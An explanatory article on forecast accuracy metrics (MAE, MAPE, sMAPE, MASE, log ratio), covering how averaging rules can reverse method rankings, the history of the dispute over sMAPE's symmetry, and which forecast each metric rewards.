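# MAE, sMAPE and the averaging of forecast errors across different tasks

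## Error metrics and averages: the terms explained

A forecast is an estimate of a value that nobody knows yet, such as next week's sales of a product or a county's population at the next census. Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with the actual values once they are known. Companies use it to choose between forecasting programs, and researchers use it to rank methods in public competitions and benchmarks.

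A forecasting method typically produces hundreds or thousands of forecasts, nearly all of them wrong by some amount. To compare methods, an evaluator has to combine each method's errors into one number. This requires an error metric, which is a formula for the size of an error, and a rule for averaging errors over days, products, places or whole datasets. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) are two of the most common metrics. One method can have a lower MAE than another but a higher sMAPE, even when both metrics are computed from the same forecasts and outcomes. Changing only the averaging rule can also reverse the ranking of two methods.

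### Actuals, forecasts, tasks and baselines

The actual, A, is the value that occurred, and the forecast, F, is the single number the forecaster gave for it. The error is the difference between them, but forecasters don't agree on which to subtract from which. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) defines it as A - F, while the textbook chapter *Error measures* uses F - A, which makes the error positive when the forecast is above the actual. The choice doesn't affect MAE or sMAPE, because both use the absolute error, |A - F|. The absolute value must be taken before averaging, because otherwise errors of +2 and -2 would average to zero even though both forecasts missed by 2.

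A task is one series, or one dataset of many series, that a method forecasts and an evaluator scores. Each task has its own units, size and difficulty.

A baseline is a simple reference method against which evaluators measure other methods. The most common is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. For data with a yearly or weekly pattern, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year ago or the same weekday last week. Omitting these baselines has misled researchers. Other researchers had tested Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, on a set of daily exchange rates without comparing it with the naive forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) made that comparison in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*. For forecasts 720 days ahead, the naive forecast had an MAE of 0.694, against 0.963 for Autoformer when they reran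 it. The naive forecast also had the smaller error at the three shorter distances they tried.

### Four metrics on one short series

Suppose a café uses 20, 24, 21 and 26 kilograms of coffee in weeks 1 to 4. At the end of week 4, a method forecasts 25, 20 and 32 kilograms for weeks 5 to 7. The café then uses 20, 25 and 40 kilograms.

| Week | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Error ÷ actual | 2 × error ÷ (actual + forecast) |
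|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 25% | 22.2% |
| 6 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 22.2% |
| 7 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% | 22.2% |
| Mean | | | 6 | 21.7% | 22.2% |

The MAE is the average of the absolute errors:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|A_t - F_t|$$

Here it is (5 + 5 + 8) / 3 = 6 kilograms.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by its own actual before averaging:

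$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|A_t - F_t|}{|A_t|}$$

That gives 21.7%. If the café had used no coffee for a week, MAPE would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

sMAPE replaces the actual in the denominator with the average of the actual and the forecast, which comes to the same thing as doubling the error and dividing by their sum:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|A_t - F_t|}{|A_t| + |F_t|}$$

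The result is 22.2%, and each of the three weeks gives the same figure. For positive numbers, sMAPE depends only on the ratio between forecast and actual, and in every week one of them is 1.25 times the other. In week 5 the forecast is 25 and the actual is 20, and in week 6 these values are swapped. The percentage error under MAPE is 25% in week 5 and 20% in week 6, but under sMAPE it is 22.2% in both. This is why the metric is called "symmetric", though whether the name is accurate is disputed.

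The absolute difference between two numbers is never larger than the sum of their absolute values, so no single sMAPE term can exceed 200%. A term reaches 200% whenever the actual is zero and the forecast is not. When both are zero, the formula gives 0/0, so the evaluator needs a convention. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, requires users of sMAPE to state which convention they use. The usual choice is to count the term as 0, which is sensible because the forecast was perfect.

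The absolute values in sMAPE's denominator matter only for data that can be negative. The M3 competition, a large forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000, left them out because all its series were positive, as Hewamalage and colleagues note. For an actual value of -4 and a forecast of 2, that older version gives an error of -600%, even though an absolute error cannot be negative.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler introduced, takes its yardstick from the past of the same series. Its denominator is the average error that a naive forecast would have made over the known history $y_1, \dots, y_T$, looking one step ahead each time:

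$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

The café's use had changed by 4, 3 and 5 kilograms from week to week, an average of 4, so the MASE is 6 / 4 = 1.5. This means the method's average error was 1.5 times the average weekly change in the history.

A method with a MASE above 1 can still beat the naive forecast. A naive forecast made at the end of week 4 would have been 26 for all three coming weeks, with misses of 6, 1 and 14, an average of 7. The method's average miss was 6. Its error ratio, which is its error on a task divided by the baseline's error on the same task, is therefore 6/7, or 0.86. MASE came out higher because its denominator comes from one-week-ahead forecasts in a calm month, while the method had to forecast up to three weeks ahead in a more variable one. *Error measures* cites competitive methods with a MASE of 2.28 on yearly data.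 It also warns that people often miscalculate MASE by taking the naive errors from the test period, which gives a defensible but different number.

For seasonal data, some evaluators use the error of the seasonal naive forecast as the denominator. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, does this. Either version breaks down when the historical values hardly change, because the denominator then approaches zero.

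### Units, size and difficulty

If the café had kept its records in grams instead of kilograms, the MAE would be 6,000, not 6. MAPE, sMAPE and MASE would not change, because the factor of 1,000 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Forecasters call MAE scale-dependent because it changes with the unit. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 units on average but poor for one that sells 30.

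The percentage metrics need a scale with a true zero. A forecast of 11 °C for an actual of 10 °C has a percentage error of 10%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 51.8 and 50, and the error is only 3.6%. MASE is the same in both units because it is a ratio of differences.

MAE works for comparing two methods on one series. But in an average over many series of different sizes, the large ones contribute nearly all of the error. Squaring the errors, as root mean square error (RMSE) does, makes this worse. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a case from the M-competition, a forecasting contest over 1,001 series in the early 1980s. One researcher had concluded that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings,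 while the other 996 had little effect.

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models estimate sixteen US economic indicators shortly before their official release. Some of the indicators are rates of a few percent and others are counts of jobs or houses. The researchers object that MAE and mean squared error mix up the quality of an estimate with the scale of the indicator, and they report that when the errors for all sixteen are added with equal weight, a few releases dominate the sum.

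Percentage errors adjust for the scale of a series but not for how hard it is to forecast. A 3% error may be excellent on one series and worse than the naive forecast on another. Armstrong and Collopy describe how a percentage error adds a control for scale to the plain absolute error, and how an error ratio, which divides a method's error by a baseline's, also controls for how much the series changed. However, if the baseline is almost exactly right on some series, every other method's ratio there becomes enormous.

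### Pooled scores and averages of task scores

A benchmark usually averages errors several times to get one number. Shchur and colleagues add up a method's absolute errors over the time points of one series and scale the sum by that series' history. They average the results over the series in the dataset, then over several test windows with different starting dates, which gives one score per method and task. To combine the tasks, they divide each score by the baseline's score on the same task and take the geometric mean of these ratios, a kind of average in which a doubling and a halving cancel.

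How much each task counts in an overall score depends on whether errors are averaged within each task first. Suppose a daily series has 365 scored days and a monthly series has 12 scored months. If an evaluator averages all 377 errors together, the daily series supplies 97% of them. If the evaluator scores each series first and then averages the two scores, each series counts for half.

There are two basic ways to combine errors from different tasks. A pooled score sums the errors over all tasks and divides by one total. An average of task scores computes a score for each task, then averages those scores with equal weight. The difference is easy to miss because the same metric can come in both forms. For example, the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actuals. An evaluator can compute it once over all series, or compute it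 for each series and average the results. *Phorecaster365* warns that these are different statistics, since the average describes a typical series and the pooled version describes total error relative to total volume. *Error measures* points out that WAPE is itself an average of percentage errors, each weighted by its actual, so in a pooled WAPE a product that sells a hundred times as much as another gets a hundred times the weight.

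Pooling the errors is also different from adding up the series and forecasting the total. Misses of +5 on one product and -5 on another add up to 10 in a pooled score but cancel in a forecast of total sales. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) gives an example from a marketplace for technical repair work. The firm's own forecasting method ranked 2nd of 19 on the monthly market total and 23rd of 25 when 1,887 customers were scored one by one. Weighting the customers by volume only raised the method from 23rd to 20th, so the dominance of large customers in the total explains little of the gap. Cancellation explains it better, because the total moved by 7% of its average level in a typical month while the median customer moved by 32%, and almost any method can forecast the smooth total tolerably well.

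### Two methods, two tasks

In this example, task 1 has a single actual value of 10,000 and task 2 has a single actual value of 10. Method X forecasts 10,300 for task 1 and 15 for task 2, while method Y forecasts 10,330 and 11.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, X | 300 | 5 | 152.5 |
| Absolute error, Y | 330 | 1 | 165.5 |
| sMAPE, X | 2.96% | 40% | 21.5% |
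| sMAPE, Y | 3.25% | 9.52% | 6.4% |

X has the lower mean MAE because it is 30 units closer on task 1, while Y is 4 units closer on task 2. Y has the lower mean sMAPE because it leads by 30.5 percentage points on task 2, while X leads by 0.3 on task 1.

The averaging rule is enough to produce the reversal, even when the metric stays the same. Pooled WAPE is 305 / 10,010 = 3.05% for X and 331 / 10,010 = 3.31% for Y, so X wins. Averaging the WAPE of each task instead gives 26.5% for X and 6.65% for Y, so Y wins. Task 1 has 99.9% of the weight in pooled WAPE.

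MASE could rank either X or Y first, depending on the tasks' history. If the past naive errors were 300 on task 1 and 5 on task 2, X would average 1.0 and Y 0.65, so Y would be ahead. If task 1 had been much steadier (a naive error of 100) and task 2 much more erratic (20), X would average 1.63 and Y 1.68, and X would be ahead again.

Changing the units can also reverse the result. Suppose task 1 is measured in visitors and task 2 in tonnes, and we convert the tonnes to kilograms. The errors on task 2 become 5,000 for X and 1,000 for Y, so the mean MAE becomes 2,650 for X and 665 for Y. Y now wins on MAE too, although the forecasts are the same. An average of MAEs over different units is close to meaningless. sMAPE has an advantage here because the conversion doesn't change it.

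When both tasks use the same units, the better ranking depends on how the forecasts will be used. If both tasks are sales in dollars and the firm cares about total error, X did better, with an error of 305 dollars against Y's 331. If the tasks are two clinics that each order their own vaccine, X's forecast gave the small clinic 50% more than it needed, and a slightly better forecast for the large clinic doesn't make up for that. Two forecasts per method are also far too few to separate skill from luck. In addition, each metric has its own rewarded forecast, the number a forecaster should state to get the lowest expected score, so X and Y may have been trying to forecast different quantities.

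## The dispute over whether sMAPE is symmetric

Forecasters introduced sMAPE because MAPE gives the same pair of numbers two different scores, depending on which one is the forecast. Others soon objected that sMAPE was the asymmetric metric. Both groups had their arithmetic right, but they meant different things by "symmetric". The dispute also left several incompatible formulas that are all called sMAPE, and some published statements about sMAPE that are wrong.

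### The numbers 100 and 150

If the actual is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 50 and the percentage error is 50/150, or 33%. If the two numbers are swapped, the error is still 50, but the percentage error is 50/100, or 50%. Spyros Makridakis, who led the M-competition, used this example in 1993 to argue that MAPE is biased. J. Scott Armstrong had made the same complaint in a 1985 book and proposed dividing the error by the average of the actual and the forecast. Makridakis proposed almost the same formula and named it the symmetric MAPE. The average of 100 and 150 is 125, so the score is 50/125, or 40%, in either order. Rob Hyndman, who introduced MASE with Anne Koehler, traces this history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight.

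The example doesn't quite support Makridakis's conclusion that "equal errors above the actual value result in a greater APE" (absolute percentage error) than equal errors below it. If the actual stays at 100, forecasts of 150 and 50 both have an APE of 50%. The two scores in his example differ because the actual, which is the denominator, changed from 150 to 100.

Armstrong had a different reason. If the quantity can't be negative, the lowest possible forecast is zero, which has a percentage error of 100%, while a high forecast can be off by 900% or 9,000%. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, distinguish this argument from Makridakis's example. On their reading, Armstrong wanted the worst low forecast (zero) and the worst high forecast (infinity) to count as equally bad. sMAPE does this, since the score approaches 200% at both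 ends.

The example of 100 and 150 does show that MAPE is biased toward low forecasts, provided the forecaster doesn't know the actual in advance. Suppose the actual is equally likely to be 100 or 150. A forecast of 100 has a percentage error of 0% half of the time and 33% the other half, an average of 16.7%. A forecast of 150 averages 25%. Both forecasts have an expected MAE of 25 and an expected sMAPE of 20%. Anyone who chose the forecast with the lower expected MAPE would therefore choose 100, because the same error counts for more when the actual is small.

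Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, cites surveys that found MAPE to be the most widely used accuracy measure in businesses, and explains that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favours those that predict too low. So the complaint that started the dispute was sound, though Makridakis worded it badly.

When Armstrong and Collopy repeated the objection to MAPE in 1992, they didn't mention Armstrong's own remedy, the adjusted MAPE. They suggested the median of the absolute percentage errors instead, which reduces the bias towards low forecasts because a few enormous percentages can't raise a median much.

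### Forecasts of 90 and 110

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, turned the charge around. Hold the actual at 100 and compare forecasts that miss by the same amount on either side. MAPE gives 10% to both 90 and 110. sMAPE gives 10.5% to the forecast of 90 and 9.5% to the forecast of 110. The gap widens quickly as the misses get larger:

| Miss (actual = 100) | Low forecast | sMAPE | High forecast | sMAPE |
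|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10.5% | 110 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 66.7% | 150 | 40.0% |
| 90 | 10 | 163.6% | 190 | 62.1% |

The difference arises because the forecast is part of the denominator. When the actual value is 100, a forecast of 190 gives a denominator of 145 (the average of the two), while a forecast of 10 gives a denominator of 55, so the same miss of 90 produces very different percentages.

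Goodwin and Lawton also showed that the relationship between sMAPE and the absolute error can be non-monotonic, meaning that a larger miss can get a lower score. In the table, the forecast of 190 is 90 too high and scores 62.1%, while the forecast of 50 is only 50 too low and scores worse, at 66.7%. Any forecast above the actual value, up to 200, scores at least as well as the forecast of 50.

Anne Koehler made the same point about equal misses in a 2001 commentary on the M3 competition. She did not cite Goodwin and Lawton's paper and may not have known of it. Researchers in other fields have run into the problem too. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) notes that sMAPE has the same range for overestimates and underestimates, but describes its scoring as significantly biased towards large forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues call sMAPE "arguably even less symmetric" than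 MAPE.

That is a fair description if symmetry means equal scores for errors of equal size, but textbook-style summaries still state the opposite. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, says that overestimates and underestimates of the same magnitude contribute equally to sMAPE, which the table above shows is false. *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), a review, says that sMAPE treats over-forecasts and under-forecasts equally, which is true or false depending on what "equally" refers to.

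### Swaps, misses and ratios

Three different properties are involved:

- Swap symmetry: the score stays the same if the actual and the forecast trade places.
- Miss symmetry: for a given actual, a forecast that is too high by some amount scores the same as one that is too low by that amount.
- Ratio symmetry: for a given actual, a forecast that is k times too high scores the same as one that is k times too low.

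The next table compares the metrics on each property, using the same numbers as before. It includes the alternative Tofallis recommends, which is 100 times the absolute value of the logarithm of forecast over actual.

| Property | Forecasts compared | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | actual 150, forecast 100; actual 100, forecast 150 | 50 and 50 | 33.3% and 50% | 40% and 40% | 40.5 and 40.5 |
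| Miss | actual 100; forecasts 50 and 150 | 50 and 50 | 50% and 50% | 66.7% and 40% | 69.3 and 40.5 |
| Ratio | actual 100; forecasts 50 and 200 | 50 and 100 | 50% and 100% | 66.7% and 66.7% | 69.3 and 69.3 |

MAE and sMAPE stay the same when the forecast and the actual value are swapped, but MAPE can change. MAE and MAPE treat over- and under-forecasts equally when they miss a given actual value by the same amount, which sMAPE does not. Of the three, only sMAPE gives the same error to forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor. Makridakis wanted the first kind of symmetry, and Goodwin and Lawton wanted the second, so he could show with correct calculations that MAPE failed his test, and they could do the same for sMAPE and theirs.

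No other denominator computed from the actual and the forecast would have satisfied everyone. A metric that uses only these two numbers and doesn't depend on their units depends only on their ratio, because dividing both by the actual is just a change of units. Swapping the two numbers inverts the ratio, so for such a metric swap symmetry and ratio symmetry are the same property. Suppose the metric has both this property and miss symmetry, and the actual is 100. Forecasts of 50 and 200 must get the same error because their ratios to the actual are inverses, and forecasts of 50 and 150 must get the same error because they miss by the same amount. Forecasts of 150 and 200 must then also get the same error, so the metric can't distinguish a forecast that is 50% too high from one that is 100% too high.

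MAE avoids the problem by keeping the units of the data. MASE avoids it by dividing by the past naive error, which doesn't change with the forecast or when the forecast and actual are swapped. Chen and colleagues also use a baseline. Their bounded error divides the absolute error by the sum of itself and the baseline's absolute error on the same point. Like an sMAPE term, it has a ceiling (here 1), but its denominator depends on the forecast only through the absolute error, so equal misses above and below the actual get equal scores. If the baseline missed by 50, a miss of 50 in either direction scores 0.5.

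### sMAPE as a function of the ratio

For positive numbers, the exact relationship between sMAPE and the ratio is short enough to derive in full. Let $x = \ln(F/A)$, so that $F/A = e^x$. Dividing the top and bottom of one sMAPE term by $A$ gives

$$\frac{2|F-A|}{F+A} = \frac{2|e^x-1|}{e^x+1}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by $e^{-x/2}$ then gives

$$\frac{2|e^{x/2}-e^{-x/2}|}{e^{x/2}+e^{-x/2}} = 2\tanh\left(\frac{|x|}{2}\right) = 2\tanh\left(\frac{|\ln(F/A)|}{2}\right)$$

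The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly equal to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when the input is large. An sMAPE term is therefore nearly equal to the absolute log ratio for small errors and approaches 2, or 200%, for large ones. Swapping F and A changes only the sign of ln(F/A), so the term stays the same.

| Off by a factor of | MAPE, too high | MAPE, too low | sMAPE | 100 × absolute log ratio |
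|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 9.1% | 9.52% | 9.53 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 40.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 69.3 |
| 5 | 400% | 80% | 133.3% | 160.9 |
| 10 | 900% | 90% | 163.6% | 230.3 |
| 100 | 9,900% | 99% | 196.0% | 460.5 |

Up to a factor of about 1.5, sMAPE and the log ratio are practically interchangeable. Beyond that, sMAPE distinguishes less and less between bad forecasts and terrible ones. Increasing the error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 adds only 32 percentage points, which is less than the sMAPE of a forecast that is 50% too high.

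Chen and colleagues count this ceiling as an advantage because a single wild forecast can't dominate the average. But the ceiling can also produce odd rankings. Suppose one method is off by a factor of 3 on each of two products, and another is exactly right on one product and off by a factor of 100 on the other. The mean sMAPE is 100% for the first method and 98% for the second, so the second ranks better. On the log ratio, the first method ranks much better, with 110 against 230. The sMAPE ranking is probably the better one if the factor of 100 comes from a mistyped actual, but the log ratio is the safer guide if it comes from a forecast that someone would have acted on.

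### Two numbers that approximate a third

sMAPE can look like a patch on MAPE, with an average put in the denominator because it happens to make the swap work. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, ask why the denominator should be the average and not, for example, the larger of the two numbers, which would also be unit-free and symmetric under swapping. Their answer starts from the premise that both numbers are imperfect. The actual comes from a measurement, and no measurement is exact, so actual and forecast both approximate some true value v that nobody knows.

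They define a number x as approximating v with relative accuracy ε if it lies between v(1 - ε) and v(1 + ε). They then look for the smallest ε at which some v exists that both numbers approximate. Let x be the smaller number and y the larger. For y to be within the allowed distance, v must be at least y/(1 + ε), and for x it must be at most x/(1 - ε). A suitable v exists only if the lower limit doesn't exceed the upper one:

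$$\frac{y}{1+\varepsilon} \le \frac{x}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying out gives y - x ≤ ε(x + y), so the smallest possible ε is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

The absolute difference between the forecast and the actual value, divided by their sum, is exactly half of an sMAPE term. For 100 and 150 it is 50/250, or 20%, and both values are 20% away from their midpoint, 125.

The same argument also yields the absolute error. If the allowed distance is a fixed amount instead of a percentage of v, the smallest distance that works is |x - y|/2, half of the absolute error. On this account MAE and sMAPE differ only in whether inaccuracy grows with the size of the quantity. Kreinovich and colleagues also derive a mixed version, in which each number may be off by a fixed amount δ before any relative error counts:

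$$\varepsilon = \frac{\max(|x-y|-2\delta,\,0)}{x+y}$$

With a δ of 10, the score for 100 and 150 is 30/250, or 12%. With a δ of 25 or more, measurement noise could account for the whole gap, so the score is zero.

The derivation treats the actual and the forecast alike, which is reasonable if the actual is itself an estimate, such as a survey-based count of infections, but much less so if it is a shop's record of how many kettles it sold. If the actual is exact, v must equal it, and the smallest ε that covers the forecast is |F - A|/A, the ordinary percentage error used in MAPE. The derivation is therefore a good reason to use sMAPE when the actual and the forecast are uncertain to a similar degree, but not when only the forecast is uncertain.

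### The log accuracy ratio

Economists had studied the same problem outside forecasting. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia's *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (1980) begins with two goods priced at 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The expensive one costs 25% more than the cheap one, but the cheap one costs only 20% less than the expensive one. Likewise, when foreign currencies rise by 25% against the mark, the mark falls by 20% against them. Finland had devalued its currency ten times since the Second World War, and people there often mixed up the two figures.

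Their paper lists ten ways to express a relative change. Most of them divide the difference between the two numbers by some kind of mean. One of these uses the arithmetic mean, which gives the sMAPE formula with the sign of the difference kept. The list also includes the natural logarithm of the ratio, which equals the difference divided by the logarithmic mean, an average that lies between the geometric and arithmetic means. For 100 and 150, the logarithmic mean is 123.3 and the arithmetic mean is 125, so the log ratio is 40.5 and sMAPE is 40.

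Logarithmic changes add up over successive steps. A rise from 100 to 150 is 40.5 log points, a rise from 150 to 225 is another 40.5, and the whole rise from 100 to 225 is 81.1 (the parts are rounded). With the sMAPE formula, the two steps are 40% each but the whole is 76.9%. Tornqvist and colleagues prove that any continuous measure of the ratio that satisfies H(pq) = H(p) + H(q) for all positive p and q must be a constant times the logarithm. Requiring it to agree with the ordinary percentage for very small changes fixes the constant at 1. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) traces the log ratio back to work by McAlister in 1879, long before their paper.

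Tofallis introduced the log ratio, the logarithm of prediction over actual, to the debate about forecasting metrics. In his simulations of data whose scatter grows in proportion to their level, the log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. He also proved that a regression that minimises the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean, so the forecaster knows which quantity the model is estimating. A model fitted to minimise MAPE doesn't predict any simple statistic.

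The log ratio has ratio symmetry without the 200% ceiling, but the lack of a ceiling is also a weakness. A forecast of 0.001 for an actual of 10 scores 921, enough to outweigh dozens of good forecasts in an average. The log ratio is also undefined if the forecast or the actual is zero. sMAPE can produce a number when the actual is zero, though not a very informative one.

### Conflicting definitions

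Anyone who wants to use sMAPE also has to find out which formula the name refers to. Armstrong's "adjusted MAPE" of 1985 had no absolute values in the denominator. Benito Flores halved it in 1986. Makridakis took the absolute value of the sum in his 1993 version, but in their report on the M3 competition in 2000 he and Michèle Hibon went back to Armstrong's formula, without citing him. In an unpublished working paper of 2004, Chen and Yang put absolute values around the actual and the forecast separately, which is the form in common use today. Hyndman compares the ranges that these researchers stated with the true ones on Hyndsight. In this table, the last column applies each formula to an actual of 10 and a forecast of -11:

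| Version | Formula for one term | Stated range | True range | Actual 10, forecast -11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 2\|A - F\| / (A + F) | 0 to 200% | unlimited in both directions | -4,200% |
| Flores | \|A - F\| / (A + F) | at most 100% | unlimited in both directions | -2,100% |
| Makridakis | 2\|A - F\| / \|A + F\| | – | 0 to infinity | 4,200% |
| Makridakis and Hibon | 2\|A - F\| / (A + F) | -200% to 200% | unlimited in both directions | -4,200% |
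| Chen and Yang | 2\|A - F\| / (\|A\| + \|F\|) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 (that is, 200%) |

The stated ranges of the older versions are wrong because a positive and a negative number can nearly cancel, and dividing by their near-zero sum produces a huge positive or negative score. Hyndman supposes that Armstrong never imagined negative values. When all data and forecasts are positive, the versions agree, except that Flores's scores are half as large. This can mislead readers, because an sMAPE of 30% by Flores's formula is 60% by the others. Some forecasts submitted to the M3 competition were negative, so the choice of formula affected the scores, and Hyndman couldn't reproduce the published scores with any of the formulas.

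The documentation of permetrics, a Python library of accuracy metrics, describes four variants of sMAPE because the literature is inconsistent. But its *SMAPE* page attributes the form with separate absolute values to Armstrong and the M3 competition, and according to Hyndman, neither used it.

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler mistakenly wrote that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily than negative ones. They defined the error as actual minus forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low, but MAPE penalizes forecasts more heavily when they are too high. Hyndman corrected this on his blog, and suspects that they were thinking of a forecast that is too large as a positive error.

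### Whether symmetry matters

Hyndman concluded that the discussions of symmetry weren't particularly useful to him, because whether symmetry matters, and on which scale, "depends entirely on the problem". This seems right, and the three properties allow a more specific answer. If every unit of error costs the same in either direction, miss symmetry is the relevant property, and MAE measures the cost directly. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* recommends sMAPE when over-prediction and under-prediction are equally costly, which is poor advice if "equally costly" means a dollar per unit. With an actual value of 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 would each cost 50 dollars, but sMAPE would be much higher for the low forecast. If the quantities range from dozens to millions, and being off by a factor of two is about equally bad at any size and in either direction, ratio symmetry is the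 sensible requirement, and sMAPE or the log ratio meets it.

Many decisions call for neither kind of symmetry. A bakery loses the cost of the ingredients when it fails to sell a loaf, and the profit when it could have sold a loaf it didn't bake. These amounts need not be equal, so even a metric that is symmetric in every sense could still be wrong for the bakery. Armstrong and Collopy make a related point about inventory control, where losses depend on the money tied up in extra stock or on lost sales, and percentages have no obvious bearing on either.

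Hyndman would use the original MAPE where it makes sense, and MASE otherwise. He sees little point in sMAPE except for comparing a new method with the published M3 results. Even that doesn't require sMAPE, because the forecasts submitted to the competition are available and anyone can rescore them with another metric.

The dispute continues. In 2025, forty years after Armstrong's complaint, *Foresight*, a magazine for forecasting practitioners, ran a special feature on the symmetric MAPE. *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) opened the feature by reviewing the history. Slawek Smyl proposed a modified formula meant to handle both large values and series full of zeros, and Stephan Kolassa replied by urging forecasters to simulate how a metric behaves before adopting it. Kolassa (2026) has since gone further, concluding in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that sMAPE is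 "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. His objections there are less about symmetry than about which forecasts score best when the actuals are small whole numbers and many of them are zero.

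## Dice rolls and slow-selling products: which forecast each metric rewards

A forecaster who knows that a die is fair knows that its six outcomes are equally likely and that their mean is 3.5. The single-number forecast with the lowest expected score still depends on the metric. It is any number from 3 to 4 under MAE, 2 under MAPE and 4 under sMAPE. The difference between metrics matters more for products that sell nothing on many days. Even if a shop sells over two hundred units of such a product in a year, a daily forecast of zero can have the lowest expected score under both MAE and sMAPE.

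### Forecasts without a stated target

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) shows what can happen when forecasters aren't told which number to aim for. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value averages 1 in the long run, with three forecasters predicting the next day's value. The statistician knows the process that generates the data and forecasts each day's true mean. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05.

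| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ actual | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The uninformed pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error and on percentage error (the third column, shown as a fraction). The optimist beats the statistician when the error is divided by the forecast. The statistician beats both of them only on squared error, because the statistician forecasts the mean, which minimises expected squared error.

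Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge as the statistician but checks which metric will be used before forecasting. Under absolute error he forecasts the median of the day's distribution, which is 0.455 times the statistician's forecast. Under the last metric he forecasts 2.366 times the statistician's number, and under percentage error he forecasts a number barely above zero. He scores best on every metric, tying with the statistician on squared error.

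Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either announce the metric in advance, so that every forecaster can optimize for it as Mr. Bayes does, or ask for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean or the median, and score the answers with a metric that is "consistent" for it. A metric is consistent for a feature if a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting that feature honestly. Asking for a "best forecast" and choosing a metric afterwards follows neither recommendation.

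The six-digit percentage errors have a separate cause. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) shows that the expected MAPE is finite only if outcomes close to zero are rare enough. It is finite if the probability of an outcome between 0 and ε shrinks in proportion to ε², but infinite for every forecast except zero if that probability shrinks in proportion to ε. Outcomes near zero are even more common in Gneiting's simulation than in the second case, so the averages in that column do not converge, however many days he simulates.

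### Why MAE rewards the median

Suppose the forecast is F, and the forecaster considers raising it by a small step d that doesn't pass any possible outcome. For every outcome at or below F, the absolute error grows by d. For every outcome above F, it shrinks by d. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

$$d\,\big[P(A \le F) - P(A > F)\big]$$

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. Once more than half lies at or below it, raising it further increases the expected error. The best forecast is therefore the median. If every number in a range has exactly half of the probability on each side, they are all equally good forecasts.

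The same step works for MAPE, except that each error is divided by its actual first. For positive outcomes, the change is

$$d\left[\sum_{A \le F}\frac{P(A)}{A} - \sum_{A > F}\frac{P(A)}{A}\right]$$

The forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is again a median, but of a distribution in which each outcome A has weight P(A)/A. An outcome of 1 therefore counts ten times as much as an equally likely outcome of 10. Because this weighting favors small outcomes, the forecast can't be higher than the ordinary median and is usually lower. The bias in the earlier example with outcomes of 100 and 150 is a special case.

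de Myttenaere and colleagues prove the equivalence for regression models, where it has a practical use: any program that can minimise a weighted absolute error can also minimise MAPE, if the user sets the weights to 1/A. They also show that the best forecast need not be unique. If the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The outcome 1 has exactly half of the total weight, so every forecast from 1 to 2 has the same expected MAPE, 40%.

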